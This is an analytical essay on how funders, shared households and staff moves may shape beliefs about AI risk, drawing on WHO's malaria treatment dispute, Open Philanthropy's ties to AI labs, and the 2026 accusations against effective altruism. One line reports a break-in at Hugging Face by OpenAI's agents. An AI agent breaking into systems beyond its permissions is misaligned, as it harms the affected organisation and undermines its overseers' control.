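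WHO's experts recommended the treatment again in April 2009, for areas with moderate to high transmission. They had new data on skin reactions and results from two more trials and UNICEF's pilot programmes. Kochi had also left. Members of the consortium had thought his influence was holding up the review, and they pressed for a new meeting, which an acting director agreed to call. People D'Souza and Parkhurst interviewed doubted that the Institute of Medicine's report had made any difference. It is hard to tell how much the recommendation was due to the new evidence and how much to the change of director.

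The recommendation has held up reasonably well. Across seven trials, the treatment reduced malaria by 30%, hospital admissions by 23% and anaemia by 21%, with no severe adverse reactions, according to *Evaluation of health system readiness and coverage of intermittent preventive treatment*. WHO's formal guidance of 2010 limited the treatment to places where resistance to the drug was not high. GiveWell, whose ratings do not depend on malaria grants from the Gates Foundation, found "strong evidence" in 2021 that the treatment prevents malaria.

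The practical benefit was much smaller than the consortium had hoped. When five districts in southern Tanzania introduced the treatment, researchers found no effect on child survival. Health services reached too few infants and often gave the drug late. By 2021 only Sierra Leone had adopted the treatment nationally, according to *Combining malaria vaccination with chemoprevention*, though stalled progress in other countries had led researchers to reconsider it.

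The scientists in this dispute seem to have reached a true conclusion that they initially overstated. Kochi may still have been right in his memo about the pressure. Some of the people Oliveira Cruz and Walt interviewed worried that junior researchers would be afraid to question the consortium's work, and one wondered whether its enthusiasm had created "a party line". Others thought the foundation should not have both paid for the research and pressed WHO to act on it. The consortium also paid for Oliveira Cruz and Walt's study, but these complaints were still published.

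WHO had made hasty decisions before without this pressure. In 1998, its malaria experts recommended the same drug for pregnant women on what *Chemoprevention for the Populations of Malaria Endemic Africa* calls "very limited evidence". So the hurried first recommendation for infants in 2006 does not prove that the foundation influenced WHO.

The foundation also funded research on a second treatment, in which health workers in parts of West Africa give preventive drugs to children under five during the malaria season. The first trial, in Senegal, found that this prevented 86% of malaria episodes, and later trials together found 75%. With evidence this strong and consistent, WHO's experts recommended the treatment unanimously at a single meeting in 2011, and the researchers formed no consortium to campaign for it. The first treatment, which had weaker evidence, led to a long dispute.

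After the infant dispute, WHO created a new malaria advisory committee with published membership and clear rules. *Inaugural meeting of the malaria policy advisory committee to the WHO*, by Abdulla, Alonso and colleagues, lists its first 15 members, three of whom had signed the grantees' letter in 2009. Better rules can make conflicts of interest visible, but they don't increase the number of independent experts.

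### A new goal for the field

In October 2007, Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, which means ending it everywhere for good. A worldwide campaign had failed in the 1960s, and the disease had then received little attention for decades. Hardly any experts expected malaria to be gone within a few decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). Kochi thought donors would do more good by spending the money on mosquito nets.

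The goal of eradication changed which research seemed worth doing. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* describes the foundation's emphasis on a vaccine to stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease. A vaccinated person could still catch malaria, but mosquitoes that bit them could not pass it on to others. Such a vaccine makes sense for someone trying to end transmission, but it would be an odd priority for someone who only wanted to protect individual children. The foundation also wanted a pill that would cure malaria and block its spread.

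Funding also shifted in the same period, though not all of the shift was due to the new goal. The share of malaria research money going to vaccines rose from 19% in 2007 to 33% in 2009, while the share for drugs fell from 46% to 31%. *G-FINDER 2010* attributes the growth in vaccine money mainly to large trials of one candidate, RTS,S, and the foundation had awarded more than $100 million in 2005 to develop that vaccine. The foundation's influence is clearer in research on mosquito control, where spending more than doubled in 2009 and the foundation supplied nearly 90% of the increase.

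The foundation also had help in changing the field's ambitions. International interest in malaria had begun to recover in the late 1990s, before the foundation became a large donor. In its strategy for 2016–2030, WHO writes of "accelerating toward elimination", which can mean ending transmission one country at a time. That is closer to the Gateses' goal than WHO's earlier focus on controlling the disease, but it isn't a promise of worldwide eradication.

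Supporters can point out that the foundation revived a neglected field and brought in other funders. It and the National Institutes of Health accounted for 95% of the growth in malaria research funding in 2008, but only 38% of a smaller increase in 2009. Critics can point to the diseases left behind. Moran and colleagues found that HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received nearly 80% of research money for neglected diseases in 2007, while pneumonia and diarrhoeal diseases, which together destroyed more years of healthy life, received less than 6%. The National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation supplied 59.5% of the total. Moran and colleagues caution that need alone should not determine budgets, since some products cost far more to develop than others and some diseases offer better scientific opportunities.

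Eradication remains distant. Malaria killed an estimated 409,000 people in 2019, twelve years after the Gateses called for it to be eradicated. That doesn't show the goal was a mistake, because nobody knows how many people would have died if the foundation had followed Kochi's advice and bought more nets.

### How far the comparison goes

Malaria researchers could correct the early optimism about infant treatment because they could repeat the experiment. The Ifakara trial took 20 months, and within a few years other teams had given the same drug to thousands more infants. The teams also used similar methods, usually randomised comparisons with a placebo, so a funder had little opportunity to promote whichever methods were biased in its favour, as happens in Holman and Bruner's model.

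Death counts provide another, less reliable check. In February 2008, the month his memo became public, Kochi announced that child deaths from malaria had fallen by 50–60% in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. The Gateses later repeated such figures. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) quotes the blog Aid Watch, which said that Kochi had relied on a dubious report and that others had already discredited the numbers. The foundation and its best-known critic had both believed good news about malaria too readily, and outsiders could check that news against health records.

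AI strategists can test some forecasts of AI's abilities in this way, but they can't run trials of whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. They also have fewer large funders to pay for a second opinion. In the infant dispute, German funders paid for the trials that raised the safety concerns, and WHO had the authority to delay a recommendation that its own donor wanted. If the consortium had been the only group able to study the treatment, and if nobody had been able to count infants' fevers, its members might have gone on believing the 59% figure.

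The malaria case is weak evidence that a dominant funder makes researchers believe something false. The treatment the foundation favoured worked, and studies the foundation helped fund showed it was less effective than its supporters had hoped. But this offers little reassurance about claims that no trial can test.

The case is better evidence that a funder can change what a field works on than that it can change what the field believes. Scientists could accept a grant to develop a transmission-blocking vaccine without believing that eradication was likely. Likewise, a researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can accept money to study how to prevent one. An outsider who counts everyone working on the problem as a believer will overestimate how many people have been convinced.

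## Shared networks and staff moves

Jobs, friendships and marriages, as well as money, connect people who work on AI strategy. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, more than for any other group in its work on AI risk. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran it. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

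The grant brought the two organisations closer still. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. Part of the network exists because Open Philanthropy thought it would be useful. It expected to gain more from the partnership than from whatever OpenAI did with the money, and it wanted to improve OpenAI's connections with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

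Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these ties, since few outsiders would otherwise have known about them. But the disclosure also suggests how hard it was to get an independent opinion. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the companies most worth working with, and it based this "in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It also consulted other labs and safety groups, and it may have relied on advisers who didn't work at OpenAI. Still, if an OpenAI researcher, an adviser to the funder and the funder's director all recommended OpenAI, those three people could have been living in the same house.

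For a time, one couple linked Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother and is now its president, married Holden Karnofsky. He later became an unpaid adviser to METR while directing Open Philanthropy's AI strategy. METR disclosed the marriage in its profile *Holden Karnofsky* and now lists him as a former adviser.

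Karnofsky's career also shows how an idea can seem to have more independent supporters than it does. At Open Philanthropy he helped design a framework under which AI companies would watch for early signs of dangerous abilities and promise in advance to have protections ready or else pause. His 2024 post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* explains that he was moving to Carnegie, a think tank, largely to continue this work. Anthropic then hired him in January 2025 to work on its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). Someone who met the idea at all three places might count three institutions in its favour. Since other people worked on it too, this support may be worth more than one person's opinion, but it is worth less than three independent ones.

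### Who moved where

Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who wrote the forecasts that many people used as a starting point, have all left the funder. Cotra now assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI at METR, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Davidson is at Forethought and also used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson*. An outsider who consults METR, Anthropic and Forethought could hear from three people who spent years working on parts of the same question for the same funder.

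Others moved between companies, governments and think tanks. Allan Dafoe went from directing GovAI to leading AI strategy and governance work at Google DeepMind, according to *Leadership & Staff*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department announced that Christiano would be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, a story that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel examined in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026).

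| Person | Move | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI to Google DeepMind | Undated | LittleSis |
| Jason Matheny | CSET, later RAND | At RAND by spring 2023 | Open Philanthropy's grant records |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, later the US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | US Commerce Department |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy to Carnegie | 2024 | *Joining the Carnegie Endowment* |
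| Holden Karnofsky | Carnegie to Anthropic | January 2025 | Mathews and Goldman |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic | November 2025 | Carlsmith |
| Ajeya Cotra | Coefficient Giving to METR | 2025 or 2026 | METR |
| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy and Britain's AI Security Institute, later Forethought | By April 2026 | Forethought |
| Caleb Watney | Institute for Progress to Coefficient Giving | After the November 2025 renaming | Coefficient Giving |
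| Page Hedley | Longview Philanthropy, later Guidelight AI Standards | 2025 or 2026 | Wang |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI to Anthropic, then resigned | September 2026 | Goertzel |

These are prominent cases, so they can't show how common such moves are. Measuring that would require tracking everyone who worked at these organisations, including those who left for ordinary software jobs. Small fields also tend to have few employers, so an AI governance specialist looking for a new job may have only a dozen places to apply.

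Still, the moves affect grantees' incentives. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving supported from its early days, and then joined Coefficient Giving to help build other policy organisations. His experience presumably helps him do that well. But if grantees can see that the funder hires from among them, they have another reason to stay on good terms with it.

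People can also hold two positions at once. Cotra sat on the board of Redwood Research while she led Open Philanthropy's technical grants, according to Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra*. A board member learns things about an organisation that a grant application would not reveal, but she also shares responsibility for its success. Even if a colleague decides on the organisation's grants, that colleague will know she is on the board.

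Training connects people who have never shared an employer. MATS, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, lists Davidson as a mentor for fellows interested in strategy and forecasting, so newcomers can learn the subject from an author of the funder's reports. Coefficient Giving credits MATS with a "meaningful" portion of safety staff, but that could mean 10% or 40%, so it is unclear how much of the field has trained this way.

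### What studies of the network measure

The largest study of who works with whom concerns the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and mapped the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of them.

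They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field. For safety researchers the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If the same people had chosen co-authors at random, about 51 of the 100 would have been within one field. So researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, though about one collaboration in six is between the two.

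Other results make the divide look less stark. About half of the 4,564 authors had papers with keywords from both fields, and the percentages above seem to leave these people out or assign each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, which suggests that a few people connect the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the authors' labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from a few authors writing with very many others, as in most sciences.

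Co-authorship data leave out much of what matters for AI strategy. The study covers conference papers, while strategists mainly publish reports, blog posts and forum comments. It doesn't record whether two people lived together, took money from the same funder or read each other's drafts. Dario Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it appeared in 2016, before the study's period. Co-authors also don't necessarily agree, since they may have written the paper to settle an argument. A gap between safety and ethics is little evidence of how uniform opinions are among safety researchers, though it does suggest that they hear less criticism from people with other concerns.

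Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers, including preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". Only 59 papers seriously tried to connect the two fields' concerns, and 32 attacked the other field.

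They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tension between the fields, but their measure can't detect a refusal. A paper on how to find errors in a neural network would count as disengaged because it never mentions ethics, even though ethics may be irrelevant to its topic. The small number of attacks is perhaps more informative, since it shows that the two sides rarely quarrel in their research, although they do so loudly in public.

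The best evidence about beliefs and habits inside the safety community comes from observation. Ahmed and colleagues based a 2024 ethnography on the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of monoculture. Such a study can show how people come to rely on one another, but it can't measure how often they would have reached the same views alone.

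### Why friends agree

Even a perfect map of the network wouldn't show whether people agree because they influenced each other, since people who already think alike tend to become friends. Sociologists call this tendency homophily, and the spread of beliefs or behaviour from person to person contagion. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that observers generally can't tell the two apart.

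They start with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him. The two might also have become friends on roller coasters, through a love of thrills that also leads them to jump off bridges. Or they might both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

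The proof concerns traits that researchers haven't measured, such as a love of thrills:

1. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden traits.
2. If people with similar traits become friends, it is also a clue to Ian's.
3. Ian's hidden traits affect what he does next.

Joey's behaviour will therefore predict Ian's even if Joey has no effect on him. Knowing that Joey acted first doesn't rule this out, and neither does adjusting for age, education or Ian's own past behaviour, unless the measured traits capture everything relevant about the hidden ones.

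Suppose half the people in a city enjoy speculative arguments. Of these, 80% come to expect an AI catastrophe, compared with 20% of everyone else. In 90% of friendships, either both people enjoy such arguments or neither does, and friends never discuss AI. A person whose friend expects a catastrophe will then have a 64% chance of expecting one too, compared with 36% for a person whose friend does not. A journalist who saw this clustering in a survey might easily conclude that the belief was spreading between friends.

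One well-known way to separate influence from shared traits uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while shared traits might be expected to work equally in both directions. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found a difference between the two directions. This can happen when the people named in one-sided friendships have different traits from the people who name them. Such a difference is plausible in AI strategy, where a few well-known forecasters have many readers they've never met.

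If friends copy one another's opinions, a trait they share can predict an opinion without causing it. Many people who fear AI are young, male and left-leaning, but that doesn't show that any of these traits makes people fear AI.

Dates can sometimes rule out a particular influence. Carlsmith published his case for taking catastrophe seriously in 2021, four years before he joined Anthropic, so his salary there can't have been the source of the idea. His friends, or his colleagues at Open Philanthropy, could still have influenced him.

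A training programme could test for influence more directly by assigning desks or housemates by lottery, recording everyone's timelines on the first day and asking again six months later. If the views of randomly assigned housemates converged more than those of other fellows, homophily couldn't explain it, because the housemates didn't choose each other.

Even if homophily explained all of the agreement, it wouldn't be good evidence. The people in the imaginary city never influenced one another, but they may agree only because they share a taste.

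### Whether a community can talk too much

Close contact might cause mistakes even among people who reason well and never try to fit in. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with computer simulations of researchers choosing between two options. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors who know that an old drug works 50% of the time and that a new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time. As in Holman and Bruner's model, everyone uses whichever treatment they currently think is better and learns from the results, here with 1,000 patients a round. But no company interferes, and doctors see only their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, they learn nothing more about it and the mistake becomes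 permanent.

Zollman compared groups of doctors who all talk to each other with rings in which each doctor talks only to two neighbours. The fully connected groups settled sooner but were wrong more often. A run of unlucky results with the new drug could put everyone off it at once, whereas in a ring some doctors wouldn't hear about them and would keep testing.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other numbers, and the ring's advantage mostly disappeared. In groups of ten, it was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the ring was right 100% of the time and the fully connected group 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, compared with 20 for the connected group. So less contact helps only if there are few researchers, they collect little data at a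 time and the options are nearly equal.

Even then, they argue, there are better remedies than keeping people ignorant of each other's results. Some researchers can keep testing an unpopular option, or the community can demand more data before it settles on an answer. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that diversity matters most when the problem is hard, but grants that limiting contact to preserve it slows agreement and can split a community into hostile camps.

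The claim that advanced AI may be near (*soon*) fits these conditions poorly. Even if strategists reached a premature consensus, AI companies would go on producing evidence about what their models can do. The claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic (*bad*) looks more like a hard problem, because few people study it and rival views may predict much the same events for years.

The model best fits a choice between plans. If most of the community once dismissed a global pause, as Scott Alexander recalls, few people would have tried to win support for one, and the community would have learned little about how much support a pause could get. It would have been useful for a few stubborn people to work on it anyway, even if the majority was right.

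People in a network can put pressure on one another as well as share evidence. In the simulations in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), researchers also want to act like their neighbours, and this generally makes them less likely to choose the better option. The calorie-guessing experiments showed that it also matters who has the most connections. According to Zollman, a group whose members average one another's opinions does best if the best-connected people are also the most reliable. Whether Karnofsky's central position was good for the field therefore depends partly on how good his judgement was.

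### The accusations of 2026

Politicians and journalists took an interest in these connections in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest. He warned in a post that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival, and more than a hundred million people saw it within a day. Goertzel argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by effective altruists.

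Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and Coxon's decision to give up the shares supports that. Goertzel's better point is about what the public should have learned. If Coxon already had this fear when he joined the company, his resignation shows how strongly he holds it, but is weaker evidence for what many readers probably concluded, that he saw something frightening there.

Members of the Trump administration attacked the movement in the same weeks. Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that his department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". These remarks show that officials disliked the movement but add no evidence that it had coordinated anything.

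The most detailed version of the charge came on 29 October. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to use three events to build support for a government-mandated slowdown: Coxon's resignation, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and an open letter in which AI company employees asked for a slower pace. The evidence consists largely of connections:

- **The letter's organisers.** Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an EA conference in 2016, was a director at Longview Philanthropy and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.
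- **A donor.** Hedley's colleague Steven Adler gave money to a political committee financed mostly by a group that Anthropic funds. He had also worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist.
- **Two members of Congress.** Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Wang reports that both had accepted donations from Anthropic.

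Some of this is weak even as evidence of a connection. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so it would be an odd place to recruit people to slow that progress. American law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so donations listed under Anthropic's name would have come from its employees or its political committee.

The connections to Longview and Coefficient Giving make it likely that some of these people knew one another. Getting 1,300 people (by Wang's count) to sign the same letter also took coordination, but the organisers did this openly, and the letter named both nonprofits.

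To support the stronger claim that the alarm was "premeditated", Wang would need evidence, such as messages or plans, that people meant to create alarm whatever happened. The break-in was a real event that OpenAI itself disclosed, so employees and politicians may have been reacting to it. The connections would look the same if like-minded people had simply responded to the same news.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to oppose regulation were amplifying the attacks on AI safety. He accepts that the field has many well-funded groups and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. He is right that the accusers' motives deserve the same scrutiny, but tracing either side's funding can't show which side is right.

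Critics of the administration told Nolan and Forlini that the attacks distracted from growing public concern. In one poll, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Most of them have surely never met an effective altruist, so friendship and grants can't explain their views directly. But they may have heard the idea from people in the network, so the poll is poor evidence that the public reached it independently.

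Some people named in the dispute deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), many consider Dario Amodei a key figure in its early days, but he now denies any link. He may well reject its philosophy, but he advised Open Philanthropy in 2017 and shared a house with its director, so a count of self-declared effective altruists would miss some important members of the network.

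Williams made the opposite charge on 19 November, arguing that effective altruism is too close to AI companies, too open to handing the future to AI, and should give way to "humanists". The claim about closeness is well supported. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both went from the funder to Anthropic, and a nonprofit linked to the couple behind Good Ventures holds a stake in the company. But these ties don't show whether the newcomers made Anthropic more cautious or Anthropic made them more willing to accept a race. In September 2026 Amodei was warning about the pace of AI while his company kept building it, which is compatible with either possibility.

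## What happened when funding was withdrawn

Two withdrawals of funding provide some evidence of what people would believe without the money, which lists of grants and friendships can't show. The FTX Future Fund, which got its money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, collapsed in November 2022. Good Ventures, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, announced in June 2024 that it was leaving several areas.

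A grant might sustain three different things, and each leads to a different prediction about what happens when it stops:

| What the money sustained | What people who lose it should do |
|---|---|
| Their beliefs | Become less worried about AI than similar people who kept their funding |
| Their activity | Do less work but go on believing the same things |
| Their outward agreement | Start to voice doubts they had kept to themselves |

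More than one of these could be true of the same person. The comparison in the first row matters because news about AI can make everyone more worried at once. If another funder quickly replaces the money, the withdrawal doesn't properly test any of these predictions.

### The Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million and expected to add about $25 million soon (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

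AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money, less than biosecurity or the effective altruism movement received. Even so, AI got $20 million in about four months, a rate of $60 million a year, which is more than Open Philanthropy gave in technical safety grants in 2024.

| Who chose the grants | All grants | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 ($31 million) | 60 ($11 million) |
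| Staff, from an open call | 69 ($26 million) | 15 ($5 million) |
| Staff, in other ways | 25 ($73 million) | 1 (about $4 million) |

The last AI figure is the total minus the other two. The fund gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets, and they chose most of the AI grants. All of these budgets came from one fortune and disappeared in the same week, although the number of regrantors had made the fund look like a remedy for centralised decisions.

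When the fund launched, its staff hoped the open call would attract sympathetic outsiders, such as technology founders who had read Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. More than 1,700 people applied within three weeks, but most of the applications that interested the staff came from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's priorities. This suggests that funding is better at attracting people who already share the funder's views than at persuading others, though three weeks is a short time for anyone to change their mind.

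The fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some university researchers never received money they had been promised. Others, fearing a "clawback", tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. In a clawback, a bankrupt company recovers money it paid out before it failed and uses it to repay creditors.

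Clawbacks could greatly reduce the value of a grant. FTX sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. By its own account, Lightcone returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees, which left it with about 35%. The case also took up most of its director Oliver Habryka's energy for a year.

Other funders paid for some of the work instead. Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, had been counting on a Future Fund grant to pay his salary for a period of research, some of which he had already done. Another funder gave him part of the money, and Open Philanthropy paid the rest.

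The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also helped, but its money did not always add to the total. Around the start of 2023, one organisation received $200,000 from SFF while discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then offered enough to cover the organisation's lower budget, minus the SFF grant. The organisation could carry on, but SFF had in effect saved Open Philanthropy $200,000.

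Open Philanthropy also lost money. Its available assets fell by half, then recovered to about three quarters of the original amount. It raised its bar for grants and later decided to keep the higher bar. Yet its annual giving across all causes nearly doubled in two years, to over $750 million (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*), and it chose to expand its work on global catastrophic risks.

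Nobody seems to have published a count of what became of all 262 grants, but several projects outlived the fund, and it is hard to find a topic in AI strategy that ended with it. AI Impacts, a research group, had received up to $250,000 to repeat its 2016 survey of AI researchers, and in 2023 it ran the larger survey of 2,778 researchers. The fund's prize for essays on AI lapsed, though Open Philanthropy later held a similar contest. Regranting stopped, then resumed at Manifund, which, unlike the Future Fund, names its regrantors publicly.

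Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspects that the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022 is coming back. Young has heard that groups of friends used to perform for regrantors. If they did, some of the enthusiasm of 2022 was only outward agreement and should have faded when the funding was withdrawn. But these reports are second-hand, and it is unclear from them whether anyone was exaggerating a fear of AI or only trying to seem impressive.

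### Why Good Ventures left some areas

Good Ventures said in 2024 that the funding it was withdrawing amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. If it supplied nearly all of the $750 million that Open Philanthropy was directing each year, the withdrawals came to less than $38 million a year across causes including AI and animal welfare. Good Ventures said that it had too little capacity for so many causes, that the decision was its own rather than Open Philanthropy's, and that it was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

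The statement named no areas. Benjamin Todd's overview of AI safety funding later listed four: many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, groups linked to the rationalist community such as LessWrong and MIRI, and many think tanks outside the United States. Statements from the funders support much of the list but make parts of it less sweeping:

- **Digital minds.** This is research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berger, announcing the change for Open Philanthropy, described it as an area his staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund. So Good Ventures was declining to enter the area more than leaving it.
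- **Rationalist groups.** In the discussion under Berger's post, Dustin Moskovitz said that if the rationality community wanted a free hand in how it spent money, it should find funders who shared its outlook more fully. He objected to its habit of "decoupling", or judging ideas apart from their associations, because he thought it made room for people with fringe opinions.
- **Right-of-centre policy groups.** Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He denied that it avoided everything even slightly right of centre, and noted that it paid for Horizon fellows and others who worked with Republicans.

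Moskovitz at first agreed with a suggestion that the exits had much to do with his and Cari Tuna's reputation and with avoiding "weird" causes. He withdrew his agreement when readers reduced this explanation to public relations. He said that his energy, attention and political influence were more limited than his money, and that he did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He had also disagreed with the results of so many grants that he did not trust the community, or Open Philanthropy's judgement, by default.

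He still thought the areas that lost funding were valuable in expectation. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI was dangerous only if it became conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He also wanted to give AI safety more of his attention, so the withdrawal of funding did not mean he had stopped believing that AI is dangerous.

Moskovitz's reasons for withdrawing funding had little to do with whether the grantees were right about AI, which makes the episode useful as an experiment. If Good Ventures had left because it found the case for AI risk weak, its grantees might have changed their minds for the same reason, and nobody could have separated the effect of the argument from the effect of losing the money.

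However, the first withdrawal helped to cause the second, so they are not two independent tests. Moskovitz said that when FTX appeared, it felt as though the field was getting multiple funders, and that after FTX collapsed he became fixated on the lack of them. He also found that having a second large donor had not protected his reputation, because outsiders took him for another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

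### What became of the groups

Lightcone is the most informative case because it lost both funders. Open Philanthropy had begun to pull back before the announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists 2023 grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka says Moskovitz became more concerned about reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided.

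By its own account, Lightcone Infrastructure cut its annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million. SFF continued to fund it. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone then relied more and more on appeals to its readers. In December 2025, it said it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026 it had raised $1,457,155, about $57,000 more than that minimum, according to its *Our 2026 Fundraiser*.

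Lightcone was no less worried about AI after the cuts. In 2025 it built the website for *AI 2027* and helped MIRI launch the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It said the best way it knew to improve the world was to help more people realise that AI will be a big deal, probably reasonably soon. Habryka thinks the timelines in *AI 2027* are too short, so he isn't simply repeating his allies' claims.

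Nearly twice as many people visited LessWrong in 2025 as in 2024. This is weak evidence that the lost money didn't matter, because much of the traffic probably reflects the public's growing interest in AI, and LessWrong kept its funding for longer than Lightcone's other work did.

MIRI also kept its message, as the title of its book suggests. In the discussion of Berger's post, Habryka argued that groups such as MIRI had helped attract Buterin, McCaleb and Jaan Tallinn to the field. That would explain why unusual groups could find other backers, though it doesn't show that these three replaced any funding MIRI lost.

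Work on digital minds regained its largest potential funder in October 2025, about 16 months after the announcement, when Berger wrote that Good Ventures was open to supporting it. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Berger did not think this was a huge change, because by then Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) had already called 2024 the start of a major change in direction.

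Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much of the withdrawn funding other donors had replaced. Muehlhauser said in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from those donors to catastrophic risk work within a year, including some to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Habryka answered that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, and guessed that most projects it turned down never found another funder. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his AI governance team, and Habryka conceded that the share might be substantially lower for that team.

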